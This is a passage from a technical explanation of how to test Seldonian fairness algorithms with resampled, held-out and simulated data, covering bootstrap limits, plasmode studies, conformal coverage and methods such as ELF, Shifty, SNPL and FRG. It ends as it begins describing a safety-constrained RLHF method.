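| Solution rate stays near zero at every size | The constraint is too strict, or the search misses safe solutions | Check the candidates |
| Solution rate levels off well below 1 | The search picks candidates too close to the limit | A larger margin in the search |
| Solution rate is near 1, but performance stays below the unconstrained model's | The constraint conflicts with the objective | A looser constraint, or accept the cost |
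| Failure rate is clearly above δ | The bound is unreliable, or the program has a mistake | Fix the safety test before anything else |

In the loan experiment, the gap in loss between the quasi-Seldonian model and logistic regression shrank as the data grew, so the constraint seems to add little loss once there are enough data. In the house-price experiment by Hoag and colleagues, the Seldonian model was less accurate than ordinary regression, and collecting more data might not close that gap.

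The loan experiment's solution curve is harder to interpret because it stops at 1,000 rows, before the solution rate reaches 100 per cent. The curve might keep rising or level off, as the line-fitting problem's curve did near 80 per cent. The grade experiment is mildly reassuring, because the same toolkit reached a solution rate of 100 per cent in it. The experimenter could also check whether the curve keeps rising by drawing trial datasets larger than the base dataset, since rows drawn with replacement never run out.

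When the curves leave the cause unclear, the experimenter can look at the rejected candidates. The base dataset is the whole population, so each candidate's true g is easy to calculate. If most of them are safe, the algorithm found good candidates but lacked the data to certify them. If most are unsafe, or the search found no candidate at all, the experimenter can run the search on the full base dataset and require only that the exact g be zero or less, with no margin. If a thorough search finds nothing useful, the constraint is too strict for this kind of model. If it finds a good model, the constraint is achievable, and the trials failed because of the search or because the margin was too large.

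Suppose a lender with 1,000 records finds that its rejected candidates typically have a disparate impact ratio of 0.94. The limit is 0.9, so g is −0.04. The safety test adds a margin of 0.06, which puts the upper bound at 0.02, and the algorithm returns NSF. To shrink the margin to 0.04, the lender needs (0.06/0.04)² = 2.25 times as many records, or about 2,250. It could instead keep its current records and lower the limit to 0.88. Either change would let a typical candidate pass about half the time. The lender can then decide whether to collect 1,250 more records or accept a limit that is 0.02 lower.

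Using the experiment to make such choices can invalidate the guarantee in the final run. If the lender tunes the search on all 1,000 records and then uses 600 of them as safety data, the safety data have influenced the choice of candidate. Loosening the limit until those same records pass creates a similar problem. The lender can avoid both problems by setting the 600 safety records aside first and using the other 400 as the base dataset for the experiment. It can still draw trial datasets of 1,000 rows from those 400 records, make all its choices, and then run the safety test once on the 600.

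## What a resampled dataset can and cannot show

A lender who runs the experiment on 1,000 records learns how the algorithm would behave if those 1,000 people were the whole population, but the lender wants to know how it will behave on next year's applicants. The Seldonian Toolkit's developers acknowledge this difference in their loan tutorial, where they write that resampling does not reveal the performance or failure rate on the user's actual problem but does give "a reasonable estimate". How reasonable the estimate is depends on the bound in the safety test and on which of the three curves the lender is reading.

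### What a low failure rate adds to the proof

If the safety test uses Hoeffding's inequality, the proof already guarantees a failure rate of at most δ on the resampled population, so the trials only check the program for errors. The proof also covers the real population if the lender's records are independent draws from it.

A lender using a t bound has to argue that the approximation should work on the real population because it worked on the resampled one and the two are similar. This argument is often fair, since a thousand rows usually reproduce the spread and skew of the real data well enough to show whether a t bound is badly wrong at a given sample size.

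The argument is weakest for rare values, because the experiment can reveal a problem only if the lender's own dataset contains an example of it. In the earlier example of rare $200,000 losses, the average loss per loan must be at most $10. About two times in three, a base dataset of 4,000 loans contains no big loss. No loan in the resampled population then loses money, so the lending rule is safe there and the experiment records no failures. If the base dataset contains one big loss, the average loss in the resampled population is $50. A safety set of 2,400 rows misses that loss 55 per cent of the time, and the rule then passes the safety test, so the experiment shows a failure rate of 55 per cent.

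### Independence by construction

Rows drawn with replacement are independent of each other even if the original records were not.

Suppose 600 safety records come from 60 branches, ten from each, and losses within a branch have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the t formula assumes. An unsafe candidate at the limit passes the test about 12 per cent of the time instead of 5. An experiment that resampled the same file would give a rate of about 5 per cent, because drawing people one by one ignores which branch they came from and so removes the correlation.

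In *Statistical plasmode simulations*, a tutorial on simulating from real data, Schreck, Slynko and colleagues (2024) warn that clusters, repeated measurements and population structure violate the assumptions of standard resampling. They point to methods that resample whole blocks of rows, though most of the theory for these methods has not been set out in detail. The lender could resample whole branches this way, and the experiment would then show some of the extra failures.

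Resampling also hides change over time. If a model's gap in approval rates between men and women was 0.10 among the oldest records and 0.20 among the newest, every trial draws from a mixture with a gap of about 0.15, but next year's applicants may have a gap of 0.20 or more. And if the file contains only people the lender approved, resampling cannot add the applicants it turned away.

### How far 1,000 people can be from the population

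Even a perfectly random sample differs from its population. The German Credit dataset has 310 women and 690 men. For a fixed model that makes yes-or-no predictions, the standard error of the difference in positive rates is

√(p_w(1 − p_w)/310 + p_m(1 − p_m)/690),

where p_w and p_m are the positive rates for women and men. If both are 30 per cent, the standard error is 0.031, and more than two thirds of the variance comes from the women because there are fewer of them.

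Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.15 and a model gives positive predictions to 36 per cent of the men in the file and 24 per cent of the women. The gap is 0.12, so the experiment counts the model as safe. But the 95 per cent interval for the gap in the real population runs from 0.06 to 0.18. An unsafe model with a true gap of 0.16 would show a gap of 0.12 or less in about 9 per cent of datasets of this size.

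The loan experiment's constraint, a ratio of at least 0.9, is even harder to check on 1,000 people. At positive rates near 30 per cent, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.10, so a model that treats men and women alike in the real population would break the constraint on nearly a third of such datasets. The toolkit averages predicted probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no predictions. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.05. A ratio of 0.95 in the dataset is then compatible with a population ratio from 0.87 to 1.04.

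This doesn't undermine the guarantee for the lender's real run, because the safety test includes a margin for sampling error. The experiment evaluates each returned model on the base dataset without a margin, and none is needed as long as the result is only about those 1,000 people. The finding that the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned an unsafe model therefore applies only to them. The same limit applies to the failures of logistic regression and Fairlearn.

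### Why more trials do not help

All the trials share one base dataset. Call it B, and let p_B be the solution rate that infinitely many trials on B would give. With K trials, the variance of the estimated rate across all the base datasets the lender might have collected is

Var(p_B) + E[p_B(1 − p_B)] / K.

Only the last term shrinks as K grows. The intervals for binomial counts measure that term and leave out the first one entirely.

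We can calculate the first term in a simple case. Suppose candidate selection always picks the same model, and this model would pass the safety test exactly half the time in the real population. The base dataset estimates the model's g with a standard error proportional to 1/√1000, and the noise in the safety test is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of safety rows. A base dataset that is off by one standard error therefore moves the solution rate from 50 per cent to Φ(±√(s/1000)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

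| Rows in each trial | Safety rows | Solution rate if the base dataset is off by one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40% or 60% |
| 300 | 180 | 34% or 66% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 22% or 78% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 1% or 99% |

With 1,000 rows, increasing the number of trials from 50 to 1,000 takes twenty times as much computing but reduces the standard deviation of the estimated solution rate only from 25.5 to 24.8 percentage points.

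The left end of a solution curve is therefore more trustworthy than the right end, at least as far as the base dataset is concerned. The last row of the table also shows the risk of drawing trial datasets larger than the base dataset to see whether the curve keeps rising. The extended curve will usually settle near 0 or 100 per cent, and which one can depend on luck in the original sample.

The table exaggerates the problem when the constraint is shaping the model, because the search then adjusts the candidate to whatever the base dataset implies about the limit, and much of the error cancels. In the line-fitting problem, for example, the solution rate near 80 per cent came from the search rule and hardly depended on the details of the distribution. The ordinary baselines don't make this adjustment. If logistic regression produces a model with a true gap of 0.16 and the gap in the base dataset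 is 0.12, logistic regression may appear nearly always fair in an experiment with a limit of 0.15.

### Memorising the population

A population resampled from 1,000 rows contains only 1,000 kinds of applicant, each with one fixed label. Two real applicants with the same income, savings and credit history may differ in whether they repay. But in the resampled data, the features identify the person, so an algorithm can do well by memorizing each person's label.

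A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each applicant the label of the most similar person in its training data, is an extreme case. In a full trial of 1,000 rows, the candidate data are 400 draws from the base dataset. The chance that they include any particular person is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^400 ≈ 0.33.

Suppose the classifier classifies 70 per cent of new applicants correctly. On the base dataset, it is right about the 33 per cent of applicants it trained on and 70 per cent of the rest, so its reported accuracy is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.70, or 80 per cent. An unconstrained version trains on all 1,000 rows, which include 63 per cent of the base dataset, so its reported accuracy is 89 per cent even if it is no better on new applicants. The experimenter would then conclude that the constraint lowers accuracy by nine points, although it makes no difference on new applicants. With trials of 10,000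 rows, the reported accuracy of both classifiers exceeds 99 per cent.

This is overfitting, but the experiment can't reveal it, because what the classifier learned is true of the resampled population. The overfitting also distorts fairness results when the constraint compares error rates. If the classifier's false negative rates for men and women differ by 0.20 on new applicants, memorizing a third of each group reduces the gap on the base dataset to about 0.13. With a limit of 0.15, the experiment counts the classifier as safe, and the algorithm often returns it. In the lender's real run, the safety data would contain only people the classifier had not seen, and the test would usually reject the classifier. The experiment therefore overestimates the solution rate, but the guarantee still holds.

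Linear models are much less affected because they have too few coefficients to give each person a separate answer. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients and N rows, the average squared error of the best fit to the file is lower than the true noise by a fraction of about p/N. The German Credit data have 59 features, but some are redundant (a person who is not male is female), which leaves 47 coefficients including the intercept and makes the error about 5 per cent too low. With the nine exam scores of the 43,303 students in the grade experiment, it is about 0.02 per cent too low. The toolkit's published experiments on these two datasets used linear classifiers, so memorisation can explain little of their results. It is likely to matter more for a user who follows the same procedure with a neural network or a large decision tree.

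### The same person in the candidate data and the safety data

The calculation that gave 33 per cent also applies to the safety data. In a full trial of 1,000 rows, about 198 of the 600 safety rows describe someone who is also in the candidate data. In a trial of 100 rows, with 40 in the candidate data, the share is only 4 per cent.

Whether this is the common mistake of testing a model on its training data depends on what the experimenter uses as the ground truth.

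Suppose a lender requires an error rate of at most 25 per cent, with δ = 0.05, and that the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies about 30 per cent of new applicants. The classifier has memorised a third of the base dataset and makes no errors on those rows, so its error rate on the whole base dataset is about 20 per cent. The safety rows are fresh draws from the base dataset, so about a third of them are memorised too, and they give an unbiased estimate of that 20 per cent. The t test passes the classifier about 90 per cent of the time, which is correct because the base dataset is the population here, and the classifier is safe for it. Removing the memorised people from the safety data would bias the test, since the remaining rows would no longer represent the population.

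Now suppose the experimenter judges the same classifier on separate held-out records. In the safety test, the classifier still has an error rate of 20 per cent and passes in about 90 per cent of trials, but its error rate on the held-out records is 30 per cent. The measured failure rate is therefore about 90 per cent, even though the algorithm may be working correctly. Replacing the t bound with Hoeffding's inequality wouldn't help, because its guarantee requires the safety rows to be independent draws from the population that defines g, and here they come from a different population.

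A user who takes the toolkit's phrase "held out" literally could easily create this combination. Dividing the people before resampling avoids the overlap, because nobody can then be in both parts.

### What bootstrap theory promises

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a statistic varies from sample to sample. The idea is that the statistic's spread across resampled datasets, around its value in the original dataset, should be close to its spread across datasets drawn from the population, around its value in the population. Resampling does not bring the original dataset's value closer to the population's.

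Seldonian experiments need more than an accurate estimate of spread because they measure failure and solution rates. These rates count how often a value crosses a threshold, so they depend on the typical value's distance from the threshold as well as the noise around it. In the table of solution rates, resampling reproduces the noise correctly but not the distance. A larger base dataset doesn't fix this for a model close to the passing threshold if the largest trials grow along with it, because the error in the distance shrinks at the same rate as the noise.

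Schreck and colleagues review when the bootstrap works. For a fixed number of features, it preserves the correlations between them as the dataset grows. It works in linear models that have few coefficients relative to the number of rows. It can fail for extreme values, which fits the example of the $200,000 losses. Informally, the bootstrap also requires that repeated rows have little influence on the result, and the nearest-neighbour classifier clearly violates this.

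When a bootstrap fails, the usual remedy is to draw fewer rows than the dataset contains, and a smaller fraction of them as the dataset grows. The toolkit already draws fewer rows at every point on its curves except the last, which is another reason to trust the results at small fractions more. But Schreck and colleagues looked at how researchers choose the number of rows and found no explicit justification. Different teams had drawn 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 30,000 rows from the same dataset of 49,653 patients.

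### Plasmode simulation

Most of that work comes from medical statistics, where researchers call a dataset a plasmode if they built it from real data but know part of the truth about it. Franklin, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2013) developed a popular version for drug safety studies in *Plasmode simulation for the evaluation of pharmacoepidemiologic methods in complex healthcare databases*. They resampled patients' characteristics and treatments together, then generated new outcomes from a statistical model with a treatment effect they chose. They wanted to preserve the complex relationships in health records, which ordinary simulations leave out.

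A patient who appears twice in a plasmode can have two different outcomes, whereas a borrower who appears twice in the toolkit's resampled loan dataset always has the same label.

However, each patient's treatment is still resampled along with their characteristics. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make sound methods look faulty. Many methods for estimating treatment effects rely on the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. That probability might be 0.4 in the real population, but it is 0 or 1 in the resampled population because each set of characteristics comes with the treatment that one patient received.

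Shaw and colleagues compared this design with one that resamples only the characteristics and generates a new treatment for each patient from a fitted model. They ran 100,000 replications of each scenario. One synthetic problem had a rare outcome and 10,000 patients. In it, a method that weights patients by their probability of treatment had a bias of 9.4 per cent under the first design and 0.05 per cent under the second. A regression with the correct outcome model had almost no bias under either. An experimenter using the first design would have ranked the methods wrongly. Larger samples would not have corrected the ranking, because the false bias shrinks no faster than the standard error.

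Resampling a row copies its label too, which creates the same kind of artificial certainty. Shaw and colleagues did not study classifiers, but their result suggests that methods that exploit the fixed link between a person and a label will look better than they are, while other methods will be unaffected.

They still call simulation from real data a valuable and practical tool, and recommend the second design. In a further test based on the health records of 50,337 patients, the two designs gave similar results for most methods, and generating new treatments preserved the correlations in the original data. *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios* adds that using a real dataset saves the researcher from inventing dozens of parameters, but acknowledges that scenarios built on one dataset can't differ much from each other. The toolkit's user likewise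 gets realistic correlations, but only one set of them.

### Choosing a method by simulating from one's own data

Economists have tested more directly whether conclusions about a simulated population hold for a real one. Some had proposed that a researcher choosing among several estimators should simulate data resembling the dataset at hand and pick the estimator that performs best on them. This method, known as an empirical Monte Carlo study, is appealing because the simulation is relevant to at least one real problem, the researcher's own.

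Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested whether simulations based on a researcher's own sample can identify the best estimator. They treated records of 185 trainees from an American job-training programme of the 1970s and 7,660 people from a general survey as a complete population. Because the programme had assigned places at random, they had a trustworthy estimate of its effect on earnings, $1,794. They drew 1,000 samples from this population and measured how well seven estimators recovered the effect. On each sample, they then ran the simulations that a researcher with only that sample would run, and checked which estimator performed best in them.

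Advani and colleagues tested two kinds of simulation. The placebo design gives imaginary training to people who had none, so the true effect is zero. The structured design generates new people from fitted statistical distributions. They compared both with a plain bootstrap and with choosing an estimator at random. They also repeated the study on two variants of the data. One replaced the trainees with applicants who had been refused a place by lottery, so that the effect was exactly zero, and the other ensured that the estimators' main assumption held. The table shows how much worse the chosen estimator was than the best one, on average.

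| Criterion and population | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute bias, trainees | 3,067% | 3,766% | 1,000% | 1,184% |
| Absolute bias, effect exactly zero | 30% | 42% | 10% | 19% |
| Absolute bias, assumption holds | 594% | 670% | 972% | 522% |
| Mean squared error, trainees | 18% | 16% | 8% | 142% |
| Mean squared error, effect exactly zero | 23% | 32% | 17% | 94% |
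| Mean squared error, assumption holds | 260% | 90% | 276% | 683% |

When the goal was low bias, both simulation designs did worse than choosing an estimator at random in all three populations. They did far better on mean squared error, which combines bias with variance, because they reproduced the estimators' variances well. The plain bootstrap was the best guide to mean squared error in two populations and the worst of the three procedures in the third. Advani and colleagues recommend running several estimators and comparing the results instead of trusting a simulation to pick one.

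Their estimators have no safety test, so the percentages don't carry over to Seldonian algorithms. The pattern probably does, because it matches the theory that simulation from a single dataset reproduces noise better than systematic error. A resampled experiment should therefore show fairly well whether a t bound is too narrow at 600 rows, which depends mostly on noise. It is less reliable for checking whether logistic regression breaks a fairness limit by a small amount, because that depends on systematic error and the result could change with another 1,000 people.

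The economists' design would also test the toolkit's procedure directly. An experimenter could treat the 43,303 students as the population, draw 1,000 of them as a base dataset, and run the resampled experiment on those 1,000. They could then compare its three curves with those from fresh samples of the full population. Repeating this for 100 base datasets, for example, would show how much each curve depends on the original sample. With 50 trials per data size, this would take about 100 times as much computing as the original loan experiment, or roughly 8 to 17 hours on the same laptop if the models take as long to train.

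## Held-out data, repeated splits and modelled outcomes

A lender with a large dataset can set some records aside to judge solutions and train only on the rest, rather than treat its records as the whole population. Memorising the training rows then no longer makes a solution look better than it is.

### Disjoint training sets

Suppose the lender has 100,000 records. The procedure has three steps:

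1. Choose 40,000 records at random as a truth set and keep them away from the algorithm.
2. Shuffle the other 60,000 and cut them into training sets that have no one in common.
3. Run the algorithm on each training set, and calculate the performance and g of every returned solution on the truth set.

If the records are independent draws from the population, each training set is like one the lender had collected separately, and the binomial intervals describe the failure rate in the real population. However, the lender runs out of records quickly.

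| Records per training set | Training sets | Upper limit on the failure rate if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 12 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 3 | 63% |

With δ = 0.05, the lender can confirm the guarantee for training sets of up to about 1,000 records. If the algorithm needs 5,000 records to return anything, this design can't show whether it is safe.

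The truth set has sampling error too, like the evaluation sets in the grade experiment. But here every trial uses the same truth set, and large training sets tend to produce similar models, so an unrepresentative truth set can mislabel most of the models.

The lender could get more trials by letting the training sets overlap, for example by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 1,000 records from the 60,000. In the earlier case, where a model passes the safety test half the time with 600 safety rows, the estimated solution rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points with 60 disjoint sets and about 4.3 points with the overlapping subsets. The overlapping subsets therefore give a more precise estimate, but the binomial formula understates their standard error as 1.6 points because it treats the 1,000 trials as independent. The lender needs disjoint sets for that formula to give a valid interval.

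### Splitting the same data many times

With a smaller dataset, an experimenter can divide the rows at random into a training part and an evaluation part, run the algorithm, then repeat with a new random split of all the rows. Every row gets used for both training and evaluation, but never for both in the same trial. Thomas and colleagues did this in their grade experiment. Two training sets of 1,000 from their 43,303 students share about 23 students on average, so those trials are nearly independent, but two training sets of 21,651 share about half their students.

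The overlap matters most when people calculate error bars. Suppose an experimenter measures a fixed model's average loss on 100 random subsets of 2,000 rows, all from the same 10,000 rows. The correlation ρ between two of these averages is the share of rows they have in common, here about 0.2. If one average has variance s², the mean of R of them has variance

(s² / R) × (1 + (R − 1)ρ).

This is 0.208s² for R = 100, while independent subsets would give 0.01s². The true standard error is therefore 4.6 times as large as the one calculated by treating the splits as independent. Adding more splits cannot reduce the variance below 0.2s², which is the variance of a single average over all 10,000 rows.

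### Coverage in conformal prediction

Researchers often use repeated splits to test conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs a trained model and a score that is high when an answer fits an example badly. The method calculates the scores of the correct answers for n calibration examples and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where

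k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new example, it returns every answer with a score at or below the threshold. This set of answers contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and new examples.

The coverage from one particular calibration set may be higher or lower. Call it C. If the scores have no ties, C is distributed like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which gives

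C ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90 and C has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Coverage is below 90 per cent for 46 per cent of calibration sets, which would be the failure rate if a user treated 90 per cent coverage as a behavioural constraint, even though the conformal guarantee holds exactly. To bring the failure rate below δ = 0.05, the user could take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Coverage would then be below 90 per cent for only 2.5 per cent of calibration sets, but the answer sets would be larger.

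An experimenter can only estimate C, by counting correct sets among v validation examples. This count has a beta-binomial distribution, meaning a binomial distribution whose success probability is itself a draw from the beta distribution. With μ = k / (n + 1), the standard deviation of the measured coverage is

√( μ(1 − μ)/v × (v + n + 1)/(n + 2) ).

For v = 400 this is 0.033, compared with 0.015 from the binomial formula. Measured coverage is below 87 per cent in about one in six correct experiments, and an experimenter who used the binomial formula would probably suspect a bug.

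Coverage is an exception to the warning about overlapping splits, because whether a validation score is below the threshold depends only on how the scores rank. If the model is fixed and there are no ties, random splits of any dataset produce the beta-binomial distribution, and the measured coverages from different splits are independent. A histogram of coverage over 1,000 splits is therefore a good way to check the program, but it can't be used to check whether the dataset resembles the population. The warning does apply to the size of the answer sets and the solution rate of a Seldonian algorithm, because both depend on the data.

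### Delayed effects of a prediction

These designs all assume that the dataset records the outcome that g measures. A lender that cares about applicants' savings two years after a decision has a harder problem, because its records contain only the effects of an old classifier's decisions. A new classifier would have decided some cases differently, and the lender has no data on what would have happened in those cases.

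*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* presents ELF, an algorithm that deals with this by reweighting the recorded effects, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the old classifier gave a person a positive prediction with probability 0.5 and the new one would do so with probability 0.8. If the person got a positive prediction, ELF multiplies the recorded effect by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the prediction was negative, it multiplies by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The reweighted effects are right on average under two main assumptions. The old classifier must have had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make, and the effect of a prediction must not depend on which classifier made it. ELF then uses these values in the usual candidate selection and safety test.

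The researchers tested ELF on records of young people in foster care in the United States. The classifiers used five features to predict whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care. The researchers resampled the job labels so that employment depended on race as well as on the features. They also invented the delayed effect:

effect = w × prediction + (1 − w) × noise.

The prediction is 0 or 1, and the noise is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for White people and 1 for Black people. The weight w sets how much the prediction matters. For each group, the new classifier's average effect had to be at least as good as the old one's, with δ = 0.10 for each constraint.

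ELF used a t bound, with 60 per cent of the rows as candidate data and 40 per cent as safety data. The researchers ran 500 trials and judged each classifier on a much larger dataset that the algorithms had not used. The baselines were logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and quasi-Seldonian algorithms. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms used the five fairness definitions from the grade experiment.

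With w = 0.9, ELF never returned an unfair classifier in 500 trials, which puts the joint failure rate below 0.6 per cent. ELF returned nothing with fewer than 1,000 records. With 4,096, it returned a classifier in 91 per cent of trials, so the conditional failure rate there is below 0.7 per cent. The baselines always violated the constraint for Black people and usually violated the other constraint too. They were more accurate, at over 90 per cent with 1,000 records compared with ELF's 83 per cent. The researchers had also required ELF's classifiers to be at least 75 per cent accurate.

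The formula makes this problem simpler than it looks. The noise has the same average under every classifier, so it cancels, and apart from sampling error each constraint becomes

g = w × (old positive rate − new positive rate).

A classifier is safe if it gives each group at least as many positive predictions as the old classifier did. The baselines failed because they gave Black people fewer than the old classifier did, which none of them was designed to prevent. The experiment is good evidence that ELF's reweighting and safety test work when their assumptions hold. However, the finding that ordinary fairness methods do long-term harm depends entirely on the invented formula, and in real foster care more positive predictions might help or hurt.

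The amount of data ELF needs also depends on the formula. The researchers varied w from 0 to 1. As w fell, ELF returned classifiers less often because the effect of the predictions became harder to distinguish from noise, but its failure rate stayed at zero. They didn't test what happens when an effect depends on something besides the prediction and the person's race, such as the state of the job market. They acknowledge that data on long-term effects take years to collect, and that the population may have changed by then.

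### A population that changes after training

In 2022 Giguere and colleagues introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for demographic shift, in which some groups become a larger or smaller share of the population. The user provides either the new shares or an interval for each one, and Shifty guarantees fairness in the changed population with high probability.

To test such an algorithm, an experimenter needs a changed population to judge solutions on. Reweighting real records is a simple way to make one. Suppose a lender's model approves these shares of applicants:

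| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 30% | 20% |
| 30 and over | 60% | 60% |

If half the applicants of each sex are under 30, the model approves 45 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, a gap of 5 points. If 90 per cent are under 30, it approves 33 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, a gap of 9 points. With a limit of 8 points, this shift makes a safe model unsafe, even though the model treats each individual as before. The experimenter can simulate the second population from the first by giving applicants under 30 a weight of 1.8 and the rest a weight of 0.2. With these uneven weights, 1,000 records give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones.

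The reweighted truth assumes that the mix of people within each age group stays the same. If a recession changes which young people apply for loans, neither the guarantee nor an experiment built this way will account for that change.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the Shifty experiments on the same two datasets, the Brazilian students and Adult, which is used to predict people's incomes. Their results supported the claim that Shifty reliably keeps its fairness guarantee. Buchner and colleagues could not confirm Giguere and colleagues' claim that, with enough data, Shifty can do so without losing accuracy. They ran the original code with small adjustments, so a mistake in how that code creates the changed population would affect both studies.

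More recent results suggest that the loss of accuracy is serious. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty's accuracy stayed close to 0.5 on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, which is about as good as a coin toss. On Adult, its accuracy was up to 0.3 lower than with ordinary training. The comparison favours another method, STABLE, and Shifty might do better with different settings. Still, a user should no longer expect Shifty's guarantee without some loss of accuracy.

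The 2026 comparison also includes a test that doesn't require modelling the change. The researchers trained classifiers to predict income using 80,000 records of people in California, chose settings using data from three other states, and tested the classifiers on states they had not used. Shifty again lost a lot of accuracy. The differences between states are real, including differences within groups that reweighting would miss. But there are only 50 states, and a lender's future applicants may not differ from its current ones the way Ohio differs from California.

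### Logged decisions

A company deciding which customers to text has the same gap in its records as ELF's lender. If it texted someone, it doesn't know what that person would have done without the text. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the algorithm sees some facts about a person, chooses one action and observes only the result of that action. Before ELF, Metevier, Giguere and colleagues at UMass presented a Seldonian version in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019). The proof that ELF finds a fair classifier when given enough data is adapted from theirs.

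*SNPL* uses a randomised experiment, which makes the missing results easier to handle. The company gave each user one of two treatments with equal probability and recorded the cost of the text messages and whether the user stayed. To estimate the effect of a policy, an analyst can keep the users whose treatment matches what the policy would have chosen and count each of them twice. This requires no assumptions about users' behaviour, because the treatments were assigned at random. A second version of the algorithm adds a regression model that predicts the missing results. This reduces noise, but the guarantee then holds only approximately, for large samples.

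The researchers used most of the company's 1.2 million records to construct 2,949 candidate policies and kept about 13,000 for the experiment. They ran 300 simulations at each dataset size, drawing the datasets with replacement from the 13,000 records. A policy was acceptable if it did not reduce the number of users who stayed and did not raise costs by more than 50 per cent. The permitted failure rate was 0.10.

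SNPL calculates a cautious estimate for every policy, adds random noise and keeps a few promising policies. The noise limits any one record's effect on the selection, so SNPL can test the selected policies on the same data with a slightly stricter bound. The researchers compared it with splitting the data in three different proportions, and with a Bonferroni correction for all 2,949 policies. With about 12,000 records and the strict version of the guarantee, SNPL returned a new policy in 99 per cent of simulations, while none of the alternatives did so in more than 34 per cent.

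Measuring these solution rates only requires checking whether an algorithm returned a policy, but measuring the failure rates requires knowing each policy's true effect. Even with a randomised experiment, the researchers had only estimates of those effects, and some estimates were as close as 0.008 standard errors to a limit. For such a policy, 13,000 records give essentially no evidence about which side of the limit the true effect is on for the company's real users.

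SNPL never returned a policy that the researchers counted as unsafe. Data splitting had a failure rate as high as 44 per cent with 500 records or fewer when the researchers used 75 per cent of the data for selection and the approximate version of the guarantee. This is a conditional failure rate, because they counted only simulations that returned a new policy. If data splitting with these settings returned a policy in fewer than 23 per cent of all simulations, its joint failure rate was within the limit. The researchers attribute the high figure to using a large-sample approximation on too little data, and they may also be right.

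The ranking reversed in a synthetic problem where the researchers knew the truth and the policies differed more clearly. With 2,500 policies, SNPL returned a new policy in 20 per cent of simulations, the Bonferroni correction in 54 per cent and the best form of data splitting in 51 per cent. SNPL's advantage therefore seems specific to large sets of policies with small, noisy effects, which is the situation the researchers say they designed it for.

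### Representations with unknown later uses

Sometimes the experimenter can't specify the outcome. A company might convert its customer records into a compact numerical form, called a representation, and pass it to others who will use it to make predictions the company never hears about. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) requires that no model built on the representation have positive rates that differ between groups by more than ε. Its algorithm, FRG, must meet this requirement with probability at least 1 − δ.

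Since nobody can test every possible model, FRG limits mutual information, which measures how much the representation reveals about the person's group. A known inequality converts ε into this limit, which is about 0.0044 for ε = 0.2 on the Adult dataset. Mutual information is hard to calculate, so the safety test bounds a larger quantity that is easier to estimate.

The researchers held out 20 per cent of the data as the truth set. They resampled the other 80 per cent ten times and took six fractions of each resample, giving 60 training sets. Resampling the training rows but judging the algorithm on held-out rows can make a correct algorithm fail too often, as with the nearest-neighbour classifier earlier.

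With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.10, FRG returned a representation in every trial and broke the limit in fewer than 10 per cent of them. Since there were only ten trials at each size, this means it never broke the limit. With no failures in ten trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent.

The strict version was also so conservative that predictions from its representations were relatively poor. Luo and colleagues therefore tested a practical version with ε = 0.08 and a much looser limit on the estimated information, 0.32 on Adult. That is more than 70 times the strict limit for ε = 0.2, and they state that the formal guarantee no longer applies. They compared this version with four other representation-learning methods on Adult and a dataset of faces. FRG broke the limit in at most 10 per cent of trials and predicted about as well as the alternatives. But an algorithm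 with a true failure rate of 20 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of failing at most once in ten trials.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the representations are actually fair. The researchers judged each one by the gap in a few tasks, which were predicting income on Adult and predicting gender and age on the face dataset. The age task is the most informative because they tuned the algorithm without looking at the age labels. Even so, a representation that is fair for these tasks may not be fair for others, so the measured failure rate can be too low.

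A stricter test would train a model to predict the person's group from the representation. If this model labels 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women as men, it has a gap of 0.15, which exceeds a limit of 0.08. When there are two groups, no model can have a larger gap than the best possible predictor of this kind. A later paper, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), bases its guarantee on an adversary, a second model trained to predict the group from the representation.

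### Language models and a learned measure of harm

For a language model, the missing outcome is whether a response is harmful. People can judge some responses, but an experiment needs judgments of many thousands of new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trains two other models to supply these judgments. A reward model learns to score helpfulness and a cost model learns to score harmfulness, both from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. The algorithm, HC-RLHF, trains the language model to get a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold. It then tests safety on separate prompts, using a t bound.

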